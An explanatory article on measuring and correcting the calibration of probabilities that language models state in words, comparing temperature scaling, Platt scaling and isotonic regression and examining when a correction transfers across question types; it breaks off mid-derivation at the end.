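# Whether corrections to AI-stated probabilities transfer across question types

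## What is a verbalised probability, and what does it mean to recalibrate it?

A verbalised probability, or stated probability, is a number that a language model writes in its reply to say how likely its answer is to be right or an event is to happen. People use these numbers to decide which answers to accept and which to check. The numbers are often systematically wrong. For example, a model might be right on only 70% of the answers to which it attaches a probability of 90%. Recalibrating the model's probabilities means measuring this error on questions with known answers and correcting for it. However, a model may be overconfident about law and underconfident about elementary science, in which case a correction learnt on law questions would mislead on science questions. People want corrected numbers mainly for questions whose answers they don't yet know, so it matters whether the correction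 transfers to those questions.

### A number in the reply

Getting a model to state a probability takes little more than an extra line in the prompt. One template in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) opens with "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", then specifies the range (0.0 to 1.0) and the layout of the reply. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked "What is 952 − 55?" and answers 897 with a confidence of 61%. The answer is correct, but judging whether 61% was the right confidence would require a large number of answers stated at 61%.

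The 61% is text the model writes, which is different from the probabilities it computes internally. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities are about wording. Lin and colleagues point out that a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing, even if the claim itself is certain. A false sentence can also have probable wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it. The digits of "61%" are tokens too, so the model also computes a probability for writing them. That probability might be 0.3, but it would not directly measure how likely 897 is to be right.

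There are two practical reasons to use the stated number. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, and after training on human feedback, which rewards replies that human raters prefer, a model's internal probabilities may be less reliable than its stated ones. Tian and colleagues estimated the internal probabilities by sampling ten answers to each question. They found that the stated numbers were typically better calibrated for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, with mixed results for Llama 2.

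In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its uncertainty, using about 10,000 arithmetic questions. Each training example paired a question and GPT-3's own answer with a confidence equal to GPT-3's measured accuracy on that kind of question. A year later Xiong and colleagues asked five existing models, without training them, for their confidence on eight sets of questions. The stated values fell mostly between 80% and 100% and came in multiples of five. The researchers thought the models might have picked up this pattern from the way people talk about confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same bunching in newer models, with each model's three most common values making up 78% to 92% of its replies.

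Bunching limits what any correction can achieve. If a model states 95% for half of its answers, a correction based only on that number must give all of those answers the same new probability.

### Confidence in an answer, and the probability of an event

A model can give a percentage for how likely its answer is to be correct or for how likely an event is to happen, but 50% means different things on the two scales. A prompt in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) defines the event scale, on which 0 means that the event definitely will not happen, 100 that it definitely will, and 50 that either outcome is equally likely. Here 50% is a neutral midpoint, and 20% is as informative as 80%, since a 20% chance of rain is an 80% chance of no rain. A prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines the answer scale, on which 0 means that the answer has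 almost no chance of being correct, 70 means moderate confidence and 100 total certainty. This scale has no neutral midpoint at 50%. For a question with four options, 50% is twice the chance of guessing correctly at random, and for an open question such as "Who composed this?", it may be a very strong claim.

Confidences in answers also do not always follow the arithmetic of event probabilities. If exactly one of four options is correct, the four probabilities should add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models about all four options, and the average total was above 100% with every method it tried.

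One can turn an event probability into confidence in an answer by reading 20% as "no, with 80% confidence", but this can hide a bias towards "yes". Suppose a model's event probabilities are all ten points too high, so events stated at 80% happen 70% of the time and events stated at 20% happen 10% of the time. After conversion, the "yes" answers at 80% confidence are right 70% of the time and the "no" answers at 80% confidence are right 90% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the answers are right 80% of the time overall and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

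### Calibration and discrimination on 100 questions

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer is right | stated probability = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Of 100 answers given a probability of 80%, about 80 should be right. The same holds for forecasts of events, so it should rain on roughly 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain.

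Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and uses only three values.

| Stated probability | Questions | Right | Share right | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points | 34 × 0.05² + 6 × 0.95² = 5.5 |
| 80% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 15 points | 26 × 0.20² + 14 × 0.80² = 10.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 10 × 0.40² + 10 × 0.60² = 5.2 |

A reliability diagram plots the fourth column against the first. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, which means overconfidence. (Some authors swap the axes, as Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023) do in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, and overconfidence then lies above.)

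The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. Answers are sorted into bins by stated probability, and the ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's mean stated probability and its accuracy, weighted by the bin's share of the questions. With one bin per value, this gives 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.12. The result can depend on how the bins are drawn, especially when the stated values sit on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang obtained an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers, using the same GPT-5.2 replies to a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Small differences in ECE between two studies may therefore reflect only the choice of bins.

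The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The last column adds up to 20.7, so the Brier score over the 100 questions is 0.207. Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero, because the Brier score also penalises probabilities that stay far from 0 and 1.

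Discrimination, which is distinct from calibration, is how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated probability in 1,076 pairs and ties in 668, so the AUROC is (1,076 + 334) / 2,100 = 0.67, where chance is 0.5. Terminology varies, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses "calibration" to mean discrimination.

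A model can be calibrated even if its stated probabilities don't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A second invented model gives the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, and states 70% for every one. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. Its Brier score is 0.210, marginally worse than that of the overconfident model, whose probabilities carried some information about which answers were right. Xiong and colleagues found a similar real case. GPT-4 was right on 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and stated 100% throughout. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated probabilities couldn't be used to identify the wrong answers.

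### What a correction does, and where it comes from

Recalibrating means passing each stated probability through a calibration map, a function that returns a corrected probability. The simplest map for the first invented model is a lookup table that replaces 95% with 85%, 80% with 65% and 60% with 50%. The common methods (temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression) use a smooth curve or a rising step function instead of a table. On the 100 questions, the lookup table lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score from 0.207 to 0.192. The AUROC stays at 0.67 because the map keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

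The error is zero because it was measured on the same questions that determined the map. A fair test needs questions that weren't used in the fitting. Suppose first that these are of the same type, drawn at random from the same pool. Some error will return, because the 85% rests on only 40 answers and has a standard error of about six percentage points. This sampling noise shrinks as more questions are used for fitting. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions for fitting and testing come from the same distribution. Tian and colleagues tested their corrections in the same way, fitting on a fifth of each dataset and evaluating on the rest. For GPT-3.5, temperature scaling cut the ECE on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, from 0.234 to 0.084. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where the stated probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, the ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.076. Because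 each correction was tested on the dataset it was fitted to, these figures don't show whether the SciQ correction would work on TriviaQA.

The invented map would make calibration worse on another type of question, one that is easier for the model, if the model's stated probabilities there were already exactly right, meaning that answers at 95% are right 95% of the time, and likewise at 80% and 60%. The map would still turn 95% into 85%, 80% into 65% and 60% into 50%. If the model uses the three values as often as before, the ECE rises from zero to 0.12. Fitting the map on ten thousand more of the original questions would not help, because it was already accurate for the questions it was fitted on (the source questions) but wrong for the questions it was applied to (the target questions).

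### What counts as a question type

A question type is a class of questions that share a subject, a difficulty, an answer format or a source. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses six question sets, including true-or-false trivia, science questions with four options, logic puzzles with five options from the American law school admission test, and a set in which the model judges a supplied answer instead of writing one. Source can matter even when subject and format look alike. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA both contain short factual questions, but trivia enthusiasts gathered the ones in TriviaQA, while TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

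In practice these features tend to change together, which makes a failed transfer hard to explain. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. Both the content and the difficulty changed, as GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the test tasks. Michael and colleagues built one question set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A wider margin makes the question easier.

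Pooling several question types can hide miscalibration within each type. For example, a model might state 80% confidence in 100 answers, 50 about history, of which 90% are right, and 50 about arithmetic, of which 70% are right. The pooled accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero and a calibration map fitted to the pooled answers would change nothing. But the stated confidence is ten points too low for history and ten points too high for arithmetic, so a user who asks only about arithmetic gets overconfident answers from a model that appeared well calibrated.

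## How do temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct a stated probability?

The three usual calibration maps come from older work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Platt (1999) fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the scores from support vector machines into probabilities. In 2002 Zadrozny and Elkan proposed isotonic regression, which assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Guo and colleagues reduced Platt's curve to a single parameter in 2017 and called the result temperature scaling. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the same formula to a test of calibration that the statistician David Cox published in 1958.

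Temperature and Platt scaling adjust the log-odds of the stated probability c, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)). A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so its log-odds are ln(9) ≈ 2.197. A stated 50% has log-odds of 0, and 10% has −2.197. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so one can multiply them by a constant or add a constant and still get a probability between 0% and 100%.

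### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number, the temperature T:

corrected probability = σ(logit(c) / T).

With T = 2, the log-odds of a stated 90% are halved from 2.197 to 1.099, which gives 75%. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. Any T above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence, while a T below 1 moves them away from 50% (forecasters call this extremising). A stated 50% does not change. The "temperature" setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words uses the same formula, but it divides the model's scores for the next token, and users usually choose it by hand instead of fitting it to known answers.

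Fitting T requires questions with known answers and a measure of error. Guo and colleagues use the log loss, which is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the corrected probability. The best T is the one with the lowest average loss. The loss for a wrong answer is 4.61 at 99% but only 1.39 at 75%, while the loss for a right answer is 0.01 at 99% and 0.29 at 75%. If a model makes many confident mistakes, the average loss is therefore lowest at a T above 1. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, instead picks the T between 0.1 and 100 that gives the lowest ECE.

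Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a computer can find the minimum in a fraction of a second. They also warn that if the model happens to answer every question in a small fitting set correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the map turns every probability above 50% into nearly 100%. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this, but the map can then never correct underconfidence.

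A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so no temperature T can lower it, and one wrong answer at 100% makes the log loss infinite for every T. One therefore has to clip the stated values first, for instance by replacing 100% with 99%. The limit is arbitrary but affects the result. With T = 2, a 100% clipped to 99% becomes 91%, and a 100% clipped to 99.9% becomes 97%. *Probability calibration*, a user guide for the popular software library scikit-learn, instead describes adding a tiny constant before taking logarithms. That prevents a numerical error but leaves 100% very far from all the other values on the log-odds scale. Clipping can affect most of a dataset. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions.

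In its original setting, temperature scaling works on the probabilities of all the possible answers together. It divides the logarithm of each by T, takes exponentials and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 90% to one of four options and splits the rest evenly. With T = 2, the 90% becomes 63%, and as T grows it approaches 25%. Correcting the stated number alone treats "right" and "wrong" as the only two options, so with T = 2 the 90% becomes 75%, and as T grows it approaches 50% even though the question has four options.

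Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, asked models for a probability for every label and showed how temperature scaling can go wrong with these numbers. The software usually expects raw scores, so it is easy to make the mistake of entering stated probabilities without taking their logarithms. A 90%/10% split then becomes 69%/31% even at T = 1, which should change nothing. On a set of film reviews, the model's stated probabilities were overconfident, but the faulty procedure gave T = 0.31, a value that would normally indicate underconfidence. Taking logarithms first solves the problem. With this correction, Mixtral's T was 1.75 on a task with six emotion labels, and scaling reduced its ECE from 16.9% to 4.9%.

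### Platt scaling

Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds an intercept b:

corrected probability = σ(a · logit(c) + b).

Temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Suppose the slope is 0.5, which matches T = 2, and the intercept is −0.693, which halves the odds. The slope moves a stated 90% from log-odds of 2.197 to 1.099, and the intercept then lowers it to 0.405, which is 60%. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a tutorial on correcting one model's reported confidence, reports a fitted slope of 0.25 and intercept of −0.45 on one group of decisions. The table compares the example with temperature scaling and with this fit.

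| Stated | Temperature, T = 2 | Platt, a = 0.5, b = −0.693 | Platt, a = 0.25, b = −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 39% |
| 70% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| 90% | 75% | 60% | 52% |
| 99% | 91% | 83% | 67% |

One usually fits a and b by minimising the log loss, which makes Platt scaling an ordinary logistic regression with the log-odds as its only input. The intercept brings a useful guarantee. Write qᵢ for the corrected probability of answer i, and yᵢ for its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to b is zero, which gives

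Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

Platt scaling fits an intercept, which makes the average corrected probability equal the accuracy on the source questions. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose a model's event probabilities are all too high, both above and below 50%. Any temperature other than 1 lowers one group but raises the other, whereas a negative intercept lowers them all.

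Papers differ in what they call Platt scaling. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) use σ(a·p + b), where p is the probability itself rather than its log-odds, and fit a and b by squared error. (Their p is the model's internal probability for its answer, but the same formula works on a stated one.) This version needs no clipping, but no choice of a and b leaves all probabilities unchanged, so it damages a model that is already calibrated, as *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves. For example, if a and b are chosen so that 50% and 90% stay the same, 70% becomes 75% and 99% becomes 94%. The log-odds version changes nothing when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. The reference page for scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* specifies the log-odds version, but because papers vary, their slopes are directly comparable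 only when they use the same formula.

Platt scaling assumes that the true correction is a straight line, even when it is applied to log-odds. According to scikit-learn's guide, it works best when the classifier's outputs for right answers and for wrong answers are each normally distributed, with the same variance. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that Platt scaling becomes perfectly calibrated as the fitting set grows, but their proof is for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs. Stated probabilities that fall on a few round numbers are far from normally distributed, so the straight line is a convenient approximation for them.

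### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression drops the straight line. Among all functions that never decrease as c rises, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between corrected probabilities and outcomes. The result is a staircase. The procedure for finding it, known as pooling adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Group the answers by stated probability and compute the share that is right in each group.
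2. Look for two neighbouring groups in which the higher stated probability has the lower share right.
3. Merge them and give both the share right in the merged group.
4. Repeat until the shares never fall.

Here is an invented set of 200 answers.

| Stated | Answers | Right | Share right | Isotonic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 56% |
| 85% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 56% |
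| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 67% |
| 95% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 67% |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% |

Answers stated at 85% were right less often than answers stated at 80%, so isotonic regression merges the two groups, which together have 28 right out of 50. It merges the 90% and 95% groups for the same reason. Together they have 67 right out of 100, so a stated 90% becomes 67%. A stated 100% needs no clipping because isotonic regression takes no logarithms.

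Isotonic regression's staircase can follow shapes that temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot. For example, a model might be well calibrated up to 80% and badly overconfident above it, and a straight line on the log-odds scale would fit that pattern poorly. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested the methods on mathematical questions, with confidence computed from internal probabilities, and found that isotonic regression often reduced the ECE most because of this flexibility.

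### Why the ranking of answers stays the same

Temperature and Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination because they apply a strictly increasing map g to the stated probabilities. Take any two answers with stated probabilities c₁ and c₂. If c₁ is larger than c₂, then g(c₁) is larger than g(c₂), and if they are equal, they stay equal. The map therefore preserves the order of the answers, including ties. The AUROC depends only on this order, so it does not change.

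Temperature scaling is strictly increasing for every positive T, as is Platt scaling when its slope is positive, so both preserve the ranking of answers by confidence. A negative slope would reverse the ranking and turn an AUROC of 0.6 into 0.4. This can happen if the more confident answers to the source questions were wrong more often, but Shen's fits for small models all had positive slopes. Clipping is a minor exception because replacing 100% with 99% creates ties with any answers already stated at 99%.

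Shen considers someone who accepts answers above a threshold and sends the rest to a human. With T = 2, accepting everything with a corrected probability of at least 75% means accepting exactly the answers stated at 90% or more. The correction therefore gives them no new set of answers to accept, and each set contains the same errors as before. It only makes the threshold easier to choose, because answers with a corrected probability of 75% are now correct roughly 75% of the time.

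All this assumes a single map for all the answers. With separate maps for law and science, a law answer stated at 90% may get a lower corrected probability than a science answer stated at 80%. The ranking within each subject stays the same, but the ranking across subjects can improve or worsen.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two answers, but it can tie them. In the invented example, it reduces six levels to four, so someone who wanted to accept answers at 95% and check those at 90% can no longer tell them apart. Across Shen's tests on small models, it reduced the number of distinct levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases. These ties can raise or lower the AUROC. On the 200 invented answers, it rises from 0.602 to 0.612 because the merged groups were in the wrong order and a tie counts for more than a reversed pair. On new answers, those at 95% may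 be correct more often than those at 90%, in which case merging them loses useful information.

### When no temperature can work

Shen proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that states more than 50% for every answer but is right less than half the time. The log-odds of each stated probability c are positive and stay positive when divided by a positive T, so σ converts them back to a probability above 50%. The average corrected probability is therefore also above 50%, which is higher than the model's accuracy.

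The bound on the ECE follows from its definition. Let w be the share of answers in each bin, q̄ the bin's average corrected probability and A its accuracy. Then

ECE = Σ w · |q̄ − A| ≥ |Σ w · (q̄ − A)| = |average corrected probability − overall accuracy| > 0.5 − overall accuracy.

The first inequality holds because gaps of opposite sign can cancel on the right side but not on the left. If the model is right on 30% of its answers, the ECE stays above 0.20 at any temperature. Raising T brings the corrected values closer to 50% and the ECE closer to the bound, so a search for the best temperature tends to end at the largest value allowed. Shen saw this in eight of 22 combinations of model and question set.

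Platt scaling's intercept can move a probability across 50%. If the model states 90% every time and is right 30% of the time, an intercept of −3.045 with a slope of 1 moves the log-odds from 2.197 to −0.847, which is 30%. If the stated values vary, lowering the intercept at any fixed slope moves the average corrected probability smoothly towards zero, and at some point it equals the accuracy. Individual levels may still be somewhat off, since the same slope and intercept apply to all of them, but the ECE no longer has a floor of 0.5 minus the accuracy. Isotonic regression has no such floor either, because its corrected values are observed frequencies.

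Results in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fit this explanation. The study corrected the stated confidence of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. It fitted each correction on half of the answers and tested it on the other half. On PopQA, which has open questions about people, places and works, the ECE was 0.568 before correction. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.302, isotonic regression to 0.075 and Platt scaling to 0.008. A temperature close to infinity moves every probability to about 50%, which would leave an ECE of about 0.30 if the model was right on a fifth of the questions. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE was 0.176 before correction, and temperature scaling did as well as Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026).

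The obstacle arises only when the correction works with a single stated number. If the model gives probabilities for all four options, a high temperature can lower the chosen option's probability to 25%, and accuracy on a four-option test rarely falls much below that. Open questions have no list of options, so the simplest remedy for them is to add an intercept.

### How much data each map needs

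Temperature scaling estimates one number from all the answers, and Platt scaling estimates two. Isotonic regression estimates a value for each step from the answers on that step alone. For a step with 20 answers and a true accuracy of 70%, that value has a standard error of ten percentage points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* notes that isotonic regression sets no minimum number of answers per step. If the top step has five answers, all correct, isotonic regression assigns 100% to every later answer on that step.

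*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on boosted trees, which are classifiers that combine many small decision trees. The study used between 32 and 8,192 examples for fitting and averaged the results over eight problems. Platt scaling had the lower squared error below about 2,000 examples. According to scikit-learn's guide, isotonic regression does at least as well from about 1,000 examples. Flexibility can also make the corrected values less accurate when there are thousands of examples but many categories. For an image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling but only to 5.0% with isotonic regression.

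A correction that is too flexible is particularly risky at the top of the scale. *Beyond ECE* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to boosted trees on 15 datasets, using a measure that rises when a model is wrong at high confidence. The measure flagged 6 datasets before correction, 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression. Someone who acts on any prediction above 99% without checking it would be safer with Platt scaling, even if isotonic regression had the lower ECE.

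These thresholds come from classifiers whose outputs take thousands of different values, so they may be too strict for stated probabilities. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rules out isotonic regression because benchmarks in its field are small, but it uses internal probabilities. Shen fitted both maps to stated confidence with only 200 questions, and they reached similar ECEs. A likely reason is that isotonic regression can have no more steps than there are distinct stated values.

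### What bunched values do to the fit

Models often state only a few distinct values. The six models in *Rescaling confidence* used between 15 and 28 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), Qwen3-32B used at most 12 distinct values on any of four classification tasks. With access to the token probabilities, one can get more distinct values by averaging over the digits the model might have written, which gave at least 630 per task.

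Bunching affects the three maps differently. If a model states 95% for every source question and is right on 70% of them, temperature scaling matches the 70% with T = 3.48, and isotonic regression fits a single step at 70%. Platt scaling has two parameters but only one observed frequency to match, so infinitely many pairs of slope and intercept turn 95% into 70%. These pairs give different results for every other stated value. A stated 80% would become 60% with a slope of 0.288 and no intercept, 33% with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −2.097, and 70% with a slope of 0. The tutorial's code selects one pair by adding a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0. The correction for a stated 80% then comes from the penalty, because the source data contain no questions with that stated probability.

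Real models are rarely this extreme, but the problem remains when one value dominates. If 180 of 200 answers are at 95%, the slope depends on the other 20, and a few lucky guesses among them can change it considerably. Tests on questions of the same type may not reveal this, because most of the new answers will again be at 95%, where the map is accurate, and the ECE will be low. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that the ECE of nearly constant scores mostly reflects whether they match the model's average accuracy. The poorly determined part of the map is used only when the model states other values, for example because a different set of questions leads it to say 80% more often.

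## What must stay the same for a correction to carry over to other questions?

A calibration map stays valid on new questions if each number the model states means the same there as it did on the questions used for fitting. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, define the ideal map as the one that turns each stated probability c into the share of answers at c that are right. Source and target questions each have their own ideal map, and the two agree exactly when

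For a correction to carry over, answers to which the model assigns the same probability c must be as likely to be right on the target questions as on the source questions. This must hold for every c that the model states on the target questions.

This transfer condition allows the model to state each value more or less often on the new questions, which may also differ from the source questions in subject, format or difficulty. If the model never stated a value on the source questions, there is no measured accuracy for that value, and the corrected probability is a guess based on neighbouring values.

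### Two ways for accuracy to fall

The first invented model gives each answer a probability of 95%, 80% or 60%, and a lookup table corrects these to 85%, 65% and 50%. The model was right on 70% of its answers. Suppose its accuracy falls to 58% on both medical and legal questions, but for a different reason in each case.

| Stated | Corrected | Source questions | Medical questions | Legal questions |
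|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 40% of answers, 85% right | 10% of answers, 85% right | 40% of answers, 75% right |
| 80% | 65% | 40% of answers, 65% right | 30% of answers, 65% right | 40% of answers, 50% right |
| 60% | 50% | 20% of answers, 50% right | 60% of answers, 50% right | 20% of answers, 40% right |
| All | | 70% right | 58% right | 58% right |

On the medical questions, the model states lower probabilities more often, but its answers at each stated probability are right as often as before. The lookup table therefore still works, with an ECE of zero. On the legal questions, the model states the same probabilities as before, but its answers are right less often at each one, and the ECE after correction is 0.12. Accuracy drops in both cases, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a correction has failed.

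The condition limits how much accuracy can change between question types. When it holds, accuracy on the target questions equals the average corrected probability. With corrected values of 85%, 65% and 50%, that average must lie between 50% and 85%, so if the model is right on only 42% of another type of question, the lookup table must be wrong there. When a model's stated probabilities separate right from wrong answers poorly, the corrected values lie close together, so even a modest change in accuracy can make the correction wrong.

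In the extreme case, a model states 95% for every answer. The ideal correction replaces 95% with the model's accuracy on the source questions. If the model is right on 88% of the source questions and 42% of the target questions, the correction assigns 88% to every target answer, and the expected calibration error on those answers is 0.46. The correction carries over only if the two accuracies are equal.

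In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) asked Qwen3 8B the same open questions in six languages and included a baseline that used only the model's accuracy in French. The baseline's AUROC was 0.50, but its ECE averaged only 0.04. The ECE was probably low because accuracy was similar across languages, at 18% in French and between 12% and 26% in the others.

A change in the mix of stated values is harmless only if the map is accurate at each value. In the earlier example, isotonic regression merged the answers stated at 80% and 85% and corrected them all to 56%, although 60% of the answers at 80% were right and only 50% of those at 85%. On questions where the model states 85% but never 80%, the corrected 56% is six points too high, even though the accuracy at 85% has not changed. Temperature and Platt scaling have a similar weakness. If a straight line fits the log-odds only roughly,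 it tends to fit best at the values most common among the source questions.

A correction can still help when answers stated at the same probability are right more often on one type of question than on another. Suppose answers stated at 90% are right 75% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones. A correction fitted on the easy questions lowers 90% to 75%, which reduces the error on the hard ones from 40 points to 25. A correction fitted on the hard questions lowers 90% to 50%, which increases the error on the easy ones from 15 points to 25. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found the same asymmetry with internal probabilities. Corrections fitted on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but those fitted on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse.

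### Why one number can stand for different accuracies

A question is equally hard for a model whichever set contains it, so moving to another question type changes only which questions come up. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) defines this change as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given input does not. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) calls covariate shift "rather benign in principle", because a classifier that gives the right probability for each input needs no adjustment when the mix of inputs changes.

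A stated probability compresses a whole question into one number, and questions with the same number can differ in how likely the model is to get them right. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, gives an example of two inputs that share the same compressed value but tend to have different outcomes. The source data contain both inputs in equal numbers, and the target data contain only one of them. The compressed value is the same in both datasets, but the outcomes associated with it differ, so no reweighting based on that value can repair the prediction. The paper is about prediction intervals, but the argument applies equally to stated probabilities.

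Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations. Suppose it states 80% for 100 questions of each kind and is right on 95 of the capitals and 65 of the citations. The pooled accuracy is exactly 80%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated, as in the earlier example of history and arithmetic. If w is the share of questions about capitals, the accuracy at a stated 80% is

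0.95w + 0.65(1 − w) = 0.65 + 0.30w,

which equals 80% only when w is one half. With 20 questions about capitals for every 80 about citations, it is 71%. For someone who asks only about citations, it is 65%.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that the expected calibration error (ECE) of LLaMA-65B's internal probabilities was lower over all 57 MMLU subjects together than on most of the individual subjects. Sampling noise can explain part of such a gap, since it raises the ECE of small question sets, but Li and colleagues found the same gap on a larger dataset.

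Fitting one correction to many types does not solve the problem. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to pooled data from 76 versions of an image collection, nearly all of them degraded in some way. Calibration on the individual versions was much worse than the pooled results suggested. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the error from such differences among cases with the same score "grouping loss", and found that it remained significant in image and text classifiers even after recalibration. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in language models too, for example between groups of questions that differed in popularity.

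Such differences do no harm if they average out the same way in both question types. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the transfer condition holds if and only if the true probability of being right, averaged over the inputs that receive a given score, is the same in source and target. In their example, each input is a number x, the confidence is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. Source inputs centre on −0.5 and target inputs on 0.5. A confidence of 75% comes from either x = −1 or x = 1, and the true probability is 50% for both, so it doesn't matter that one is more common in the source and the other in the target. The 75% is 25 points too high in both datasets, and one correction fixes both. However, the example relies on an exact symmetry, which there is no reason to expect between, say, law and arithmetic.

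### How a change in accuracy moves the intercept

Bayes' rule separates two reasons why a stated probability may change its meaning. Let A be the model's accuracy over all the questions of a type. The odds that an answer stated at c is right are

P(right | c) / P(wrong | c) = [P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)] × [A / (1 − A)].

Taking logarithms gives

logit P(right | c) = ln[P(c | right) / P(c | wrong)] + logit(A).

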